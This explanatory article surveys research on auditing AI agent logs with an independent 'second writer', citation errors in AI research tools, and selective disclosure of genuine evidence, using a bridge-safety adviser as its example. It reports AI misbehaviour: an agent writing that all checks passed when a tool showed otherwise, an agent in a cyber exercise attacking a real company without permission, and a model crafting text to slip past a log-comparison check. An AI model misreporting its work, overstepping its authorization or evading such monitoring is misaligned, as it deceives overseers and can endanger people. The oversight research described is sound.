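| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, largely because it flagged so many logs overall. If 100 of 1,000 logs were altered, Gemini would flag about 85 of them, along with 375 unaltered ones. Claude would flag 49 altered logs and 47 unaltered ones, so about half its warnings would be wrong. Professional auditors might do better than the human readers, who were acquaintances of the researchers.

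Missing entries were especially hard to notice. The researchers also asked two of the models whether aider's logs recorded the run faithfully. Claude said that 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply were unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest logs. Both did better with the invented sentence, which Claude flagged in all 14 logs. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

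The logs still helped the three models identify the fault that the agent was trying to fix. They named it correctly in 74 to 91 per cent of runs with a log, compared with 17 per cent or less when they saw only the finished code. But they overestimated how well their answers were supported. Gemini labelled 96 per cent of its quotations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, when the true figure was 41 per cent. Claude labelled 87 per cent of its quotations this way, when the true figure was 69 per cent. An engineer who asks an AI to review the adviser's log should therefore check where the reviewer's quotations come from, even if its conclusion sounds right.

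It also matters which AI does the review. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an audit based on self-reported logs as "a narrative, not evidence". In the paper's theoretical model, an auditor that relies on the provider's own logs and uses the same family of models as the system it audits finds nothing in the worst case.

### Adding a second writer

Dai and colleagues propose a second writer, a party outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Whatever a harness puts in its log, it has to call the model and act on the computer, so the second writer records activity at those two points. It records each request to the model and each reply, along with the programs that start and the files that change.

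A short program then compares the two records. An entry that appears only in the second writer's record was omitted from the harness's log, and one that appears only in the harness's log was invented or rewritten.

The fairest test used 84 runs of three harnesses with a model that the researchers hadn't used before. They fixed all the comparison rules before the first run, and the program checked one log at a time, as an auditor would. It reported 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. In 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, it also reported tool calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. It raised no false alarms on any of the 84.

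An earlier test shows why fixing the rules first was important. The program caught 109 of 115 alterations in that test, but with the rules the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. Most of these false alarms had a harmless cause: a run's last tool output never goes back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for this and a few similar cases, the program still flagged only one clean log. Real deployments will probably need similar adjustments for every new log format.

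The researchers later ran two more harnesses under the fixed rules. The comparison caught 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms, though the researchers had to correct how their scoring program read the altered logs from one harness. Because the tests covered only 140 clean logs in total, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent.

They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write made-up text that would get through. It failed in all 65 attempts with new text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because the program checked only that somebody had said the sentence at some point. A one-line fix that counts each genuine sentence only once caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

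A harness might defeat the comparison by showing the model the same false information that it writes to the log. In 14 runs, the researchers had a harness replace any failed test result with a passing one before the model saw it. The model based its replies on the false result, so the record of its messages contained the false result too. But the computer had separately recorded that the test program ended with an error. That record exposed the replacement in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to replace, and checking it raised no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

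### What the second writer can't see

The second writer's record can't be used to check the instructions that the harness writes for the model, so an invented instruction goes unnoticed. If the harness alters the last tool output of a run, that record shows only whether the program ended with an error, not what it printed. One of the two missed alterations was of this kind.

The second writer also has to be independent. Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs it is honest. If the adviser's operator runs both the harness and the second writer, the operator can rewrite both records so that they agree. The company that provides the AI model may have a third copy of the model calls. In the 84-run test, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the second writer's record exactly. For the two harnesses the researchers added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters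 of the calls.

The results may not fully carry over to a bridge adviser. The tasks were all software repairs that took at most seven minutes, and software tests give a clear pass or fail that the computer can record. An adviser might spend hours reading reports. The second writer can record that the adviser opened a report, but if the adviser misreads it, there is no equivalent of a failed test to record.

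### The AI's own explanation

Some logs also contain the AI's stated reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log this, including the plans an agent rejected and how the information it found influenced its decisions.

Such notes can help the engineer a lot. If the adviser wrote "the 2024 report is out of date, so I'll disregard it", she knows that the adviser opened the report and why it claims to have set the report aside, and she can check whether the report really is out of date. With an early checkpoint, the log also shows that the adviser gave this explanation at the time, so the operator can't replace it with a better one after an inquiry begins.

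What the AI writes in the log remains its own account, even when a second writer recorded every word. Dai and colleagues write that "a witness to the saying is not a witness to the said". In one of their logs, a tool reported only that a test file hadn't changed, but the AI wrote in its next message that all checks had passed.

The city can check some statements in the reasoning against other records. If the adviser wrote that it had compared the strain readings with the gauge's calibration record, the file server should show that it opened that record. But the city can't use server records to confirm a statement about motives, such as that the ultrasonic test had convinced the adviser and the photograph hadn't mattered. The model may have written an explanation that doesn't describe what determined its recommendation.

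The city could learn more by running the adviser ten times with the photograph and ten times without it. If the adviser recommends closure nine times with the photograph and twice without, the photograph clearly mattered, whatever is written in the notes.

In the SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent only tool calls, so the 28 logs contain no explanation of its reasoning. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that a recorded approval doesn't show what the approver understood, and that would apply to the engineer's signature on the closure order.

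### The bridge adviser's search log

The city can keep a second log itself, because the adviser searches the city's files. The file server can record each search and each document the adviser opens, and the city can send the adviser's calls to the AI model through a gateway that it controls. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems with several agents, also has independent witnesses number the entries on each channel they watch, such as tool calls or messages between agents. As with numbered sensor readings, a skipped number reveals a missing entry. The numbering doesn't help with a channel that nobody watches, such as the open internet if the adviser can reach it through the operator's network.

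Suppose the adviser's log lists twelve opened documents and the file server lists thirteen. The extra one is the 2024 report, so the engineer knows what to ask about. The adviser's log might also list a calibration record that the server doesn't. The adviser may have invented that step, or it may have used a copy it had saved the week before. The 37 clean logs flagged in Dai and colleagues' work are a good reason to ask before accusing anyone.

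The engineer also needs to know which records should exist. Wu and colleagues note that a missing record isn't always an omission. If the adviser never requested a second ultrasonic test, there is no result to log. If it did request one, there should be a result, and a missing one needs explaining. They recommend specifying in advance which events require which records, and by when. A missing result also shouldn't count as proof that the adviser never requested the test, because the operator could then excuse one missing record by leaving out another.

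They also warn that a complete record of one attempt gives no information about other attempts. The operator could run the adviser five times, get "keep it open" four times and "close it" once, and send the city the full, signed and accurate log of the fifth run. Every entry would match the server's record of that run. To find out about the other four, the city would have to check everything the server and the gateway had recorded that morning, not just the entries for the run it received.

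## How can an AI mislead with nothing but genuine sources?

An AI adviser can mislead the city in three ways while every signature in its file stays valid. It can cite a source for a claim that isn't in it. It can accurately repeat a source that is wrong. Or it can choose or arrange accurate sources so that they point to a false conclusion. An operator who runs the adviser five times and sends only the fifth run is selecting deliberately. But selection can also mislead unintentionally, because a search engine ranked some documents above others or because training rewarded answers that people found persuasive.

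Suppose the adviser writes that the inspector found a crack in girder 7. If the inspector's signed report mentions only a mark in the paint, the engineer can discover this by opening the report. If the report says "crack" but the inspector was looking at girder 9, she has to send somebody back to the bridge. If there was a crack and the adviser left out the record of its repair, the report and the girder may both seem to confirm the claim, and she doesn't know that the repair record she needs exists.

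### When the source doesn't say it

The crudest version is a citation to a page that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave when answering research questions. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the addresses didn't work. For 3 to 13 per cent, the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy, so the researchers concluded that the AI had probably invented the address.

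The system with the highest rate, a Google research agent, gave about 113 addresses per question, so an average report contained about 15 invented ones. Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but the true rates may be lower, because the archive doesn't save every page and a dead page that it missed would count as invented.

Invented web addresses are fairly easy to remove. The researchers gave three other models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of links that the tool confirmed as broken fell to less than 1 per cent, although it couldn't classify another 10 to 20 per cent, often because a website blocked automated visitors. A request for a signed copy would also expose an invented page.

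But a working link only shows that a page exists. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked whether the pages supported the answers. They put 303 questions to nine public AI search and research tools, split each answer into statements, and had GPT-5 compare each statement with the pages the tool listed. A relevant statement counted as unsupported if none of those pages backed it up. The table gives August 2025 results for the research tools and for GPT-5's ordinary web search. The last column covers only questions about public controversies.

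| Tool | Sources listed per answer | Unsupported statements | Answers that gave only one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18 | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 web search | 14 | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 33 | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 57 | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 4 | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 8 | 97.5% | 63.1% |

Listing many sources didn't guarantee that they supported the answer. YouChat listed the most, but it never cited two-thirds of them in its answers, and three-quarters of its relevant statements weren't supported by any source it listed. Even GPT-5 deep research, which did best, attached about a fifth of its citations to statements that the cited page didn't support.

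The highest figures may be too high. The researchers couldn't read about 15 per cent of the pages, so a statement that only one of those pages supported may have counted as unsupported. GPT-5's judgements also correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 checks). It is odd that Perplexity had almost no supported statements when 58 per cent of its citations led to a supporting page, even though the two measures don't cover exactly the same statements. The gap between the best tool and the rest is probably real, but newer versions may perform differently.

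In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined where such errors come from in three research systems with public source code. Each system divides the work among several AI agents. Some search for and summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and a main agent writes the final report. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in about 1 to 15 per cent of sampled sentences, compared with 62 per cent for an agent that summarised all the results of a search together.

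In one of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, the main agent introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports. About 31 per cent of its errors were statements that the material it had received didn't fully support. The rest were faults in the citations, such as a missing reference for a statement that did have support. So a bad citation doesn't necessarily mean that the statement is false.

The study used only 20 research questions, and its automatic labels matched human labels on 76 per cent of 50 sentences. Still, the pattern is plausible. An adviser that combines an inspection report with the strain readings and a maintenance record has more ways to go wrong than one that summarises the report alone. It can also credit a statement to the wrong document or claim more than the three documents jointly support.

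### When the source says it and is wrong

Researchers knew early on that an exact quotation doesn't make an answer true. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions and backed each answer with a passage from a web page. The software could force the passage to match the page word for word, so the system couldn't invent a quotation.

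People judged 80 per cent of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions to be both plausible and supported by the quotation. For questions that needed an explanation, the figure was 67 per cent. When GopherCite skipped the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent.

Then Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They had told raters not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false, but raters could still mark a false answer as supported if they didn't know it was false. A rater can check whether a quotation supports an answer without knowing whether either is true.

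The city might have a signed 2019 maintenance record for the replacement of girder 7, when the contractor actually replaced girder 9. An adviser that quotes the record exactly will pass every test of citation quality, and the engineer may conclude that girder 7 is only six years old and so unlikely to have a fatigue crack.

A wrong source can also influence an answer without being cited. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, but only 24 were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained copies of an AI model on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on unrelated text, then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

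Of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on the unrelated text. Most of the questions didn't mention arson. Some answers included the claim without the number 183, so a fact-checker who searched for the false number would have missed them. The experiment was small, and the result varied a lot between the three training runs on the false posts (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12).

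If the bridge adviser learned something false about this type of steel during its training, the city's file server would have no record of it. The adviser's log could be complete and accurate yet not contain the source of the error.

### Two signed tests out of ten

Selective reporting of genuine results can do as much damage as a false source. Suppose the laboratory tests one spot on girder 7 ten times with ultrasound. Each test has a 0.8 probability of detecting a dangerous crack if there is one, and a 0.05 probability of a false alarm if there isn't. Two tests are positive and eight are negative. The laboratory signs all ten results, but the adviser sends the engineer only the two positive ones.

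Before seeing any results, the engineer puts the chance of a dangerous crack at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. She can update the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of each result, which is the probability of that result if there is a crack divided by its probability if there isn't. A positive test has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. A negative test has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21.

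| What the engineer sees | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds of a crack | Probability of a crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The two positive tests | 16 × 16 = 256 | 28 to 1 | About 97% |
| All ten tests | 256 × 0.21^8, or about 0.001 | 1 to 9,100 | About 0.01% |

The two signed results alone make a dangerous crack look almost certain, but all ten results together nearly rule it out. A cracked girder would produce exactly two positives in ten about 7 times in 100,000, compared with about 7 times in 100 for a sound girder.

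Multiplying the ratios is only valid if the tests are independent, meaning that for a girder in a given condition, one result doesn't make another more or less likely. Ten tests at the same spot probably aren't fully independent. Suppose 5 per cent of dangerous cracks lie at an angle that reflects the sound away from the probe, so tests at that spot only flag them through chance false alarms. The ten results would then leave the chance of a crack at a little over half a per cent, about fifty times the figure in the table. The engineer might want a different kind of test before she relaxes, but the chance would still be far below 97 per cent.

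How much the two positive results should change her estimate also depends on how the adviser chose them. If she knows that there were ten tests and that the adviser forwards two positives whenever it has them, she learns only that at least two were positive. This happens with about 9 per cent of sound girders and almost every cracked one, so the likelihood ratio is about 11.6 and the chance of a crack is 56 per cent. With forty tests, the chance would be only 16 per cent. If she knows instead that the adviser forwards every positive from ten tests, she can infer that the other eight were negative, which brings the chance back to 0.01 per cent. The files and signatures are identical in all these cases.

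The same selection can also make a cracked girder seem sound, which could kill people. Ten tests of a cracked girder will typically give eight positives and two negatives. If an adviser forwards only the two negatives, the engineer's estimate of the probability of a crack falls from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, although all ten results together would make a crack practically certain.

### The missing antidepressant trials

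Medicine has a well-documented case of this kind of selection. A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug has to register the trials it will rely on, so the FDA knows about trials that never appear in a journal. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on twelve antidepressants with the published articles. Their sample contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*.

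The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive and the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the positive trials. As *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises the findings, 22 of the other trials remained unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result. Readers could recognise only the remaining three as unsuccessful.

A doctor who read every published article would therefore have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94 per cent. The FDA's count was 38 out of 74, or 51 per cent. The published articles also made the drugs' effect look 32 per cent larger overall. The exaggeration differed by drug, and *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the effect in the FDA's data was between 10 and 41 per cent smaller than in the published data. The FDA's data did show a benefit, but selective reporting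 exaggerated it.

Some of the missing trials were published, but only in articles that combined data from several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own. Nine of these appeared nowhere, and the other 23 appeared in combined articles, which usually addressed a different question. Only 22 per cent of the trials published solely in this form had their individual results reported for the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo. A careful reader could find these trials in the literature and still not learn that they had failed.

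Some articles changed the question that a trial was supposed to answer. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer drugs, for a total of 105. Journals published 25 of the 52 trials with negative or questionable results. Ten of those 25 articles presented the trial as positive by omitting unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. Five more claimed in their summary that the treatment worked, although the results didn't show it.

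Suppose the doctor had asked an AI to summarise the literature on these drugs. Even if the AI had read all 51 articles, quoted each one accurately and left nothing out, it would still have reported that 94 per cent of the trials succeeded, because the trials had been selected for publication before it began searching. A signature on each article would have confirmed where it came from, and a complete log would have shown what the AI read, but neither would have revealed the unpublished trials.

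The bridge has the same problem if contractors send the city their reports only when they have found something to repair.

### Selection that nobody intended

Search engines can produce a biased selection by accident. Suppose the laboratory filed its ten ultrasonic results as separate documents. The two positive ones contain the phrase "possible crack", and the eight negative ones read "no indications found". When the adviser searches the city's files for "crack girder 7", a simple search engine lists the two positive results first because they contain more of the search words. If the adviser opens only the first few documents, it may give the engineer the same misleading pair as in the calculation.

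GopherCite depended on search ranking in a similar way. It sent the user's question to Google and read the top results. Menick and colleagues write that they passed documents to the model regardless of source and did nothing specific to screen out untrustworthy ones.

GopherCite also wrote its answer before its quotation. It had access to the retrieved documents while writing the answer, but it then had to find a passage that fitted what it had already written. Menick and colleagues didn't claim that the quotation was the model's reason for the answer. They found that the model could pick misleading passages even from authoritative sources, and suggested that debate between AI systems might help.

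Training can make an AI more likely to mislead with genuine sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect passages and write an answer with references. They then used about 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest.

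WebGPT's answers included references so that raters would not have to do their own research. This made rating practical, but raters then judged each answer by passages that WebGPT had chosen. If an answer quoted a persuasive page and ignored a better page that disagreed, raters would have had little chance of noticing. Raters were instructed to look for trustworthy references, which helps against bad sources but not against missing ones. This kind of training therefore rewards references that raters find convincing, which may not be the ones that best represent the evidence.

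Raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56 per cent of the time when comparing them with answers from the people who had demonstrated the task. On TruthfulQA, 75 per cent of its answers were true, which was better than plain GPT-3 but worse than people.

The person asking the question can also bias the selection. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked the tools leading questions about public controversies, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for and one against the view in the question. Every tool in the table above gave one-sided answers more than half the time. GPT-5 deep research sometimes argued for opposite sides of the same debate, depending on which side the question favoured.

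One-sided answers are sometimes right, because the evidence on some questions is lopsided. But the engineer should probably avoid asking the adviser why the bridge needs to close. If she asks that and later asks why the bridge is safe, she may get two reports with reliable sources and opposite conclusions.

### True fragments that suggest a false story

An AI can include every relevant fact and still arrange them in a way that suggests a connection nobody has established. Suppose it lists three signed records showing that a 44-tonne lorry crossed the bridge on Monday, the strain on girder 7 jumped the same day, and the inspector photographed a crack on Wednesday. Most readers would conclude that the lorry cracked the girder, but the strain may have jumped hours before the lorry crossed, and the crack may be years old.

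Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether AI models can be misled this way. They used 1,090 rumours about six news events from 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the Germanwings plane crash. For each rumour, an AI system selected truthful material about the event and arranged it into a series of posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as a fact. Fourteen AI models, including the one that had written the posts, read them and reported what they thought had happened. The researchers then showed the models the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it.

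A model read posts saying that a police officer was present when the *Charlie Hebdo* attack began, and later posts saying that he had died. It concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another set of posts, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours. The rates ranged from 42.4 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5 per cent for the older Claude 3 Haiku. The arrangement seems to have mattered a lot. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure reached 77 per cent, while a single AI doing the whole job from one prompt reached 27 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't protect the two small models tested this way, and their acceptance rates rose by 3 and 7 percentage points.

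Combining several reports didn't help much either. The researchers ran each model five times per rumour and took a majority vote, which still accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 per cent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. They also gave the posts and all five reports to an AI judge, which accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 per cent. All five reports came from the same posts, so a majority could easily share the same mistake. The judge saw five explanations of why the story made sense, which may have made it harder to notice that one link was missing.

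The researchers then looked for the post that most influenced each model. Removing it changed the model's verdict from true to false in 15.5 per cent of cases, compared with 4.8 per cent when they removed a random post. But stories with solid evidence showed similar patterns of influence. So running the adviser with and without the crack photograph can show the city that the photograph affected the advice, but not whether it should have.

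#### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to have an AI model label each post by whether it would, if accurate, establish the claim by itself. If the posts strongly suggest the claim is true but none of them establishes it, the model judging the claim gets a warning and may answer "uncertain". For the claim "the airport has closed", ten posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals would trigger the warning, while an accurate official notice of the closure would prevent it.

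The check raised a warning for 91.1 per cent of the misleading sets of posts and 4.4 per cent of ordinary sets in date order. It improved the accuracy of the four models tested by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

Those gains are less impressive than they look. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as a correct answer for a rumour, so a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66 per cent. With the check, the four models scored between 68 and 77 per cent when the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, and less with the real names. The models could answer "uncertain" only when they had the check, so some of the improvement may come from having that option.

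The check can also flag true claims that rest on several facts together. Only 39 per cent of the sets of posts arranged around true claims contained a post that established the claim by itself. The case for closing a bridge often needs a crack, a load and a calculation, none of which is enough alone. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the check to such chains of evidence, but they haven't tested that. For now, the city could treat a warning as a reason to look for the missing evidence, but not to reject the advice.

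Their experiment has other limits. The posts appeared in a simulated feed, where the models couldn't look for other sources. Most of the models were small or more than a year old, and the newest Claude model in the study did much better than the oldest. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so a model that accepted a rumour was wrong to think the posts supported it, but the rumour itself may have been true.

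The same kind of mistake has happened outside a simulation. Hu and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about a Claude agent in a cybersecurity exercise. The agent concluded that a real company was part of the exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were accessible from the exercise network. Both observations were accurate, but neither gave the agent permission to attack the company.

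### One origin behind many sources

Five documents that copied the same claim can look like independent confirmation, and so can a vote among five readers of the same posts. Suppose a report of a crack is four times as likely to appear if there is a crack as if there isn't. If the probability of a crack starts at 10 per cent, five independent reports would raise it to about 99 per cent. If four of them copied the fifth, the probability would rise only to about 31 per cent, because the copies add no evidence.

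Someone who wants to mislead the adviser can exploit this by placing the same story on many websites. The adviser's search then finds what seem to be a dozen sources, and the adviser may report that the claim is widely confirmed. People make this mistake too. Hu and colleagues cite research in which an opinion seemed more widely shared when a single source repeated it.

Repetition can also build up through ordinary publishing. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found one trial of the antidepressant duloxetine in 44 articles that pooled several trials, and another in 36. A reader who counted articles would have greatly overestimated how many patients had taken part.

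The bridge inspector might report a crack in girder 7. A maintenance firm's summary repeats his finding, the council's minutes quote the summary, and a local newspaper quotes the minutes. The adviser cites all four. If each source signs its own document, the city's tool will show valid signatures from four different signers. Unless the documents record where the claim came from, the engineer can't tell from the signatures that only one person looked at the girder.

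## Can anyone show that nothing relevant was left out?

A computer can prove that a selection left out nothing relevant if the collection has a fixed list of contents and there is an exact rule for what counts as relevant. Most collections lack at least one of these. An engineer can still make omissions easier to find, and can sometimes infer what the missing items probably contain.

### What a suspicious reader can infer from silence

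In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxed apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six, a sensible buyer assumes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven and charged more. If he says nothing, she assumes the box is empty. The seller can predict this, so he states the true number.

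Economists call this unravelling. The seller with 100 apples announces his count. The seller with 99 is then the best of those still silent, so he announces his too, and so on down. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about his product but can't misreport them.

Signatures meet part of this argument's requirements, because the adviser can't misreport a test that the laboratory has signed. Suppose the adviser's operator wants the bridge closed and sends the engineer two positive ultrasonic tests. She knows that the laboratory gave him ten results. He would have sent any other positives he had, so she can infer that the remaining eight were negative, which nearly rules out a dangerous crack.

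But she also has to know what the operator wants. If he wanted the bridge open, he would hide positive tests instead. And the selection has to be deliberate. If the adviser opened only the first two documents a search engine listed, nobody compared them with the other eight, so the absence of those eight isn't a sign that they were negative.

The inference is also weaker when the reader is short of time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If an engineer has time for only two of ten test reports and is shown two positives, she learns only that at least two of the ten were positive. In the earlier calculation, that left the chance of a crack at 56 per cent. She would do better to ask for a signed one-line count of positives and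 negatives, which takes less time to read than either report.

People aren't always this suspicious. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. An engineer who decides on an emergency closure once in ten years gets very little feedback.

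AI models may not be much better at this. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five models play a game in which a sender describes something, such as a used car, to a receiver. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts. Half of them are checkable, but the receiver has a limited number of checks. Each fact the sender states lowers its score slightly, and it is penalized if a check exposes a lie. The receiver then estimates all the facts, including any the sender left out.

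The receivers hardly marked down the missing facts. In the games with 12 facts, the total markdown was between 0.03 and 0.10, on a scale where the weights of all the facts add up to 1. In the games with 24 facts, at least three of the five models made almost no markdown. The right markdown is unclear, because a sender might leave out a good fact to save the cost of stating it.

The researchers also changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the sender could make claims without penalty and the receiver couldn't check them, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate when it could see these true values. Although this result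 comes from only one pair of models, signed evidence could plausibly affect AI advice in the same way, with less forgery and more selective sourcing, but a better-informed recipient overall.

Competition might not force AI companies to disclose, either. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that companies can attract users by flattering them and appearing trustworthy, so they have less reason to produce answers that are easy to check.

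### When there may have been nothing to show

Unravelling depends on the recipient knowing that the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. In one of his models, a manager may have no information, and one who has some can pretend to have none, so silence could mean either.

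Suppose a contractor wants the bridge open and may have a signed condition rating for girder 7. Ratings run from 0 (about to fail) to 100 (as new), and all are equally likely. There is a 50 per cent chance that nobody rated the girder. The contractor can show the rating if he has one, but he can't prove that he has none.

If the contractor shows nothing, either he has no rating, in which case the engineer's best estimate of the girder's condition is 50, or he is hiding one that is probably low. He will hide any rating below the estimate she would make if she saw nothing, which is about 41. There is a 0.5 chance of no rating (average condition 50) and a 0.207 chance of a hidden rating below 41.4 (average 20.7), so the weighted average is (0.5 × 50 + 0.207 × 20.7) ÷ 0.707 = 41.4. A contractor with a rating of 30 therefore hides it, and the engineer treats the girder as a 41.

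The more certain she is that a rating exists, the less he can hide:

| Chance that a rating exists | Ratings the contractor hides |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 100% | None |

The bottom row is Grossman's result. Even a 1 per cent chance of an innocent explanation lets the contractor hide the worst ratings, which matter most for safety.

The same ambiguity can hide how far back a record goes. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a hedge fund that trades privately before it accepts outside investors. The investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can drop a bad first year and present the rest as the whole record. A monitoring firm could do the same with strain readings by starting the file the day after a worrying peak. Jiang shows that investors trust longer records more in this situation, because a fund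 with a short history can't produce a long record.

If the engineer doesn't know how many ultrasonic tests the laboratory ran, the two positive results are very hard to interpret. Suppose she thinks two tests and ten are equally likely, and she knows that the operator forwards every positive and nothing else. The chance of a crack is about 97 per cent if there were only two tests, and about 0.01 per cent if there were ten. Taking both possibilities into account, it is about 48 per cent, so the closure decision depends largely on the number of tests, which the operator hasn't told her.

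### Numbering the tests

The laboratory can supply that number with little extra work. The ultrasonic instrument gives each test a serial number and signs that number together with the result. After the last test, the laboratory signs a closing statement, such as "girder 7, tests 1 to 10". If the adviser forwards only tests 3 and 7, the engineer knows that eight are missing and can ask for them. If the operator refuses, she can treat the missing tests as unfavourable to his case, because he can no longer claim that they don't exist.

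The closing statement matters because serial numbers alone can't reveal tests run after the last one forwarded. If she received only tests 3 and 7, she would know there were at least seven tests, but she wouldn't know about tests 8, 9 and 10.

A later model, in Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, supports the general idea. In it, investors have some chance of learning whether a company has received information, even if they don't learn what it is. The higher that chance, the less the company withholds. A serial number likewise shows the engineer that a result exists without showing the result.

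The instrument should assign each test a number when the test starts, because a technician who numbers tests afterwards can leave out the ones he dislikes. A failed test should keep its number, and the record should state why it failed. Otherwise someone could excuse a missing result by saying that the probe lost contact, and the engineer should be wary if that happens in four tests out of ten. The laboratory also has to declare every instrument it used, since a second one would have its own series of numbers.

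Numbering also doesn't reveal tests that nobody ran. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) reviews models in which the sender picks one of several tests, then decides whether to show the result or pretend the test found nothing. A contractor could order ten tests of a kind that rarely detects this sort of crack, number them correctly and forward every result. The city can prevent this by choosing the method and the test spots itself.

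### Proving that a search result is complete

Sending every test is practical when there are ten, but with ten thousand the city would want only the ones relevant to its question, plus proof that the adviser hasn't left out any that match. Database researchers have known how to do this since the early 2000s. In *Authentic Third-Party Data Publication* (2000), Devanbu and colleagues considered an owner who signs a database and a possibly dishonest publisher who answers questions about it. In the bridge example, the laboratory is the owner and the adviser is the publisher.

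Suppose the laboratory tested girder 7 at 10, 20, 35, 50 and 80 centimetres from its north end. It sorts these positions and signs each pair of neighbours: 10 and 20, 20 and 35, 35 and 50, 50 and 80. Each signature certifies that there is no test between them. The laboratory also signs a marker for each end of the list.

The city asks for every test between 30 and 60 centimetres. The adviser sends the results at 35 and 50, the neighbouring positions 20 and 80, and the three signed pairs that connect them. The city checks the following:

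1. The position 20 is below 30, so the answer starts early enough.
2. The position 80 is above 60, so the answer continues far enough.
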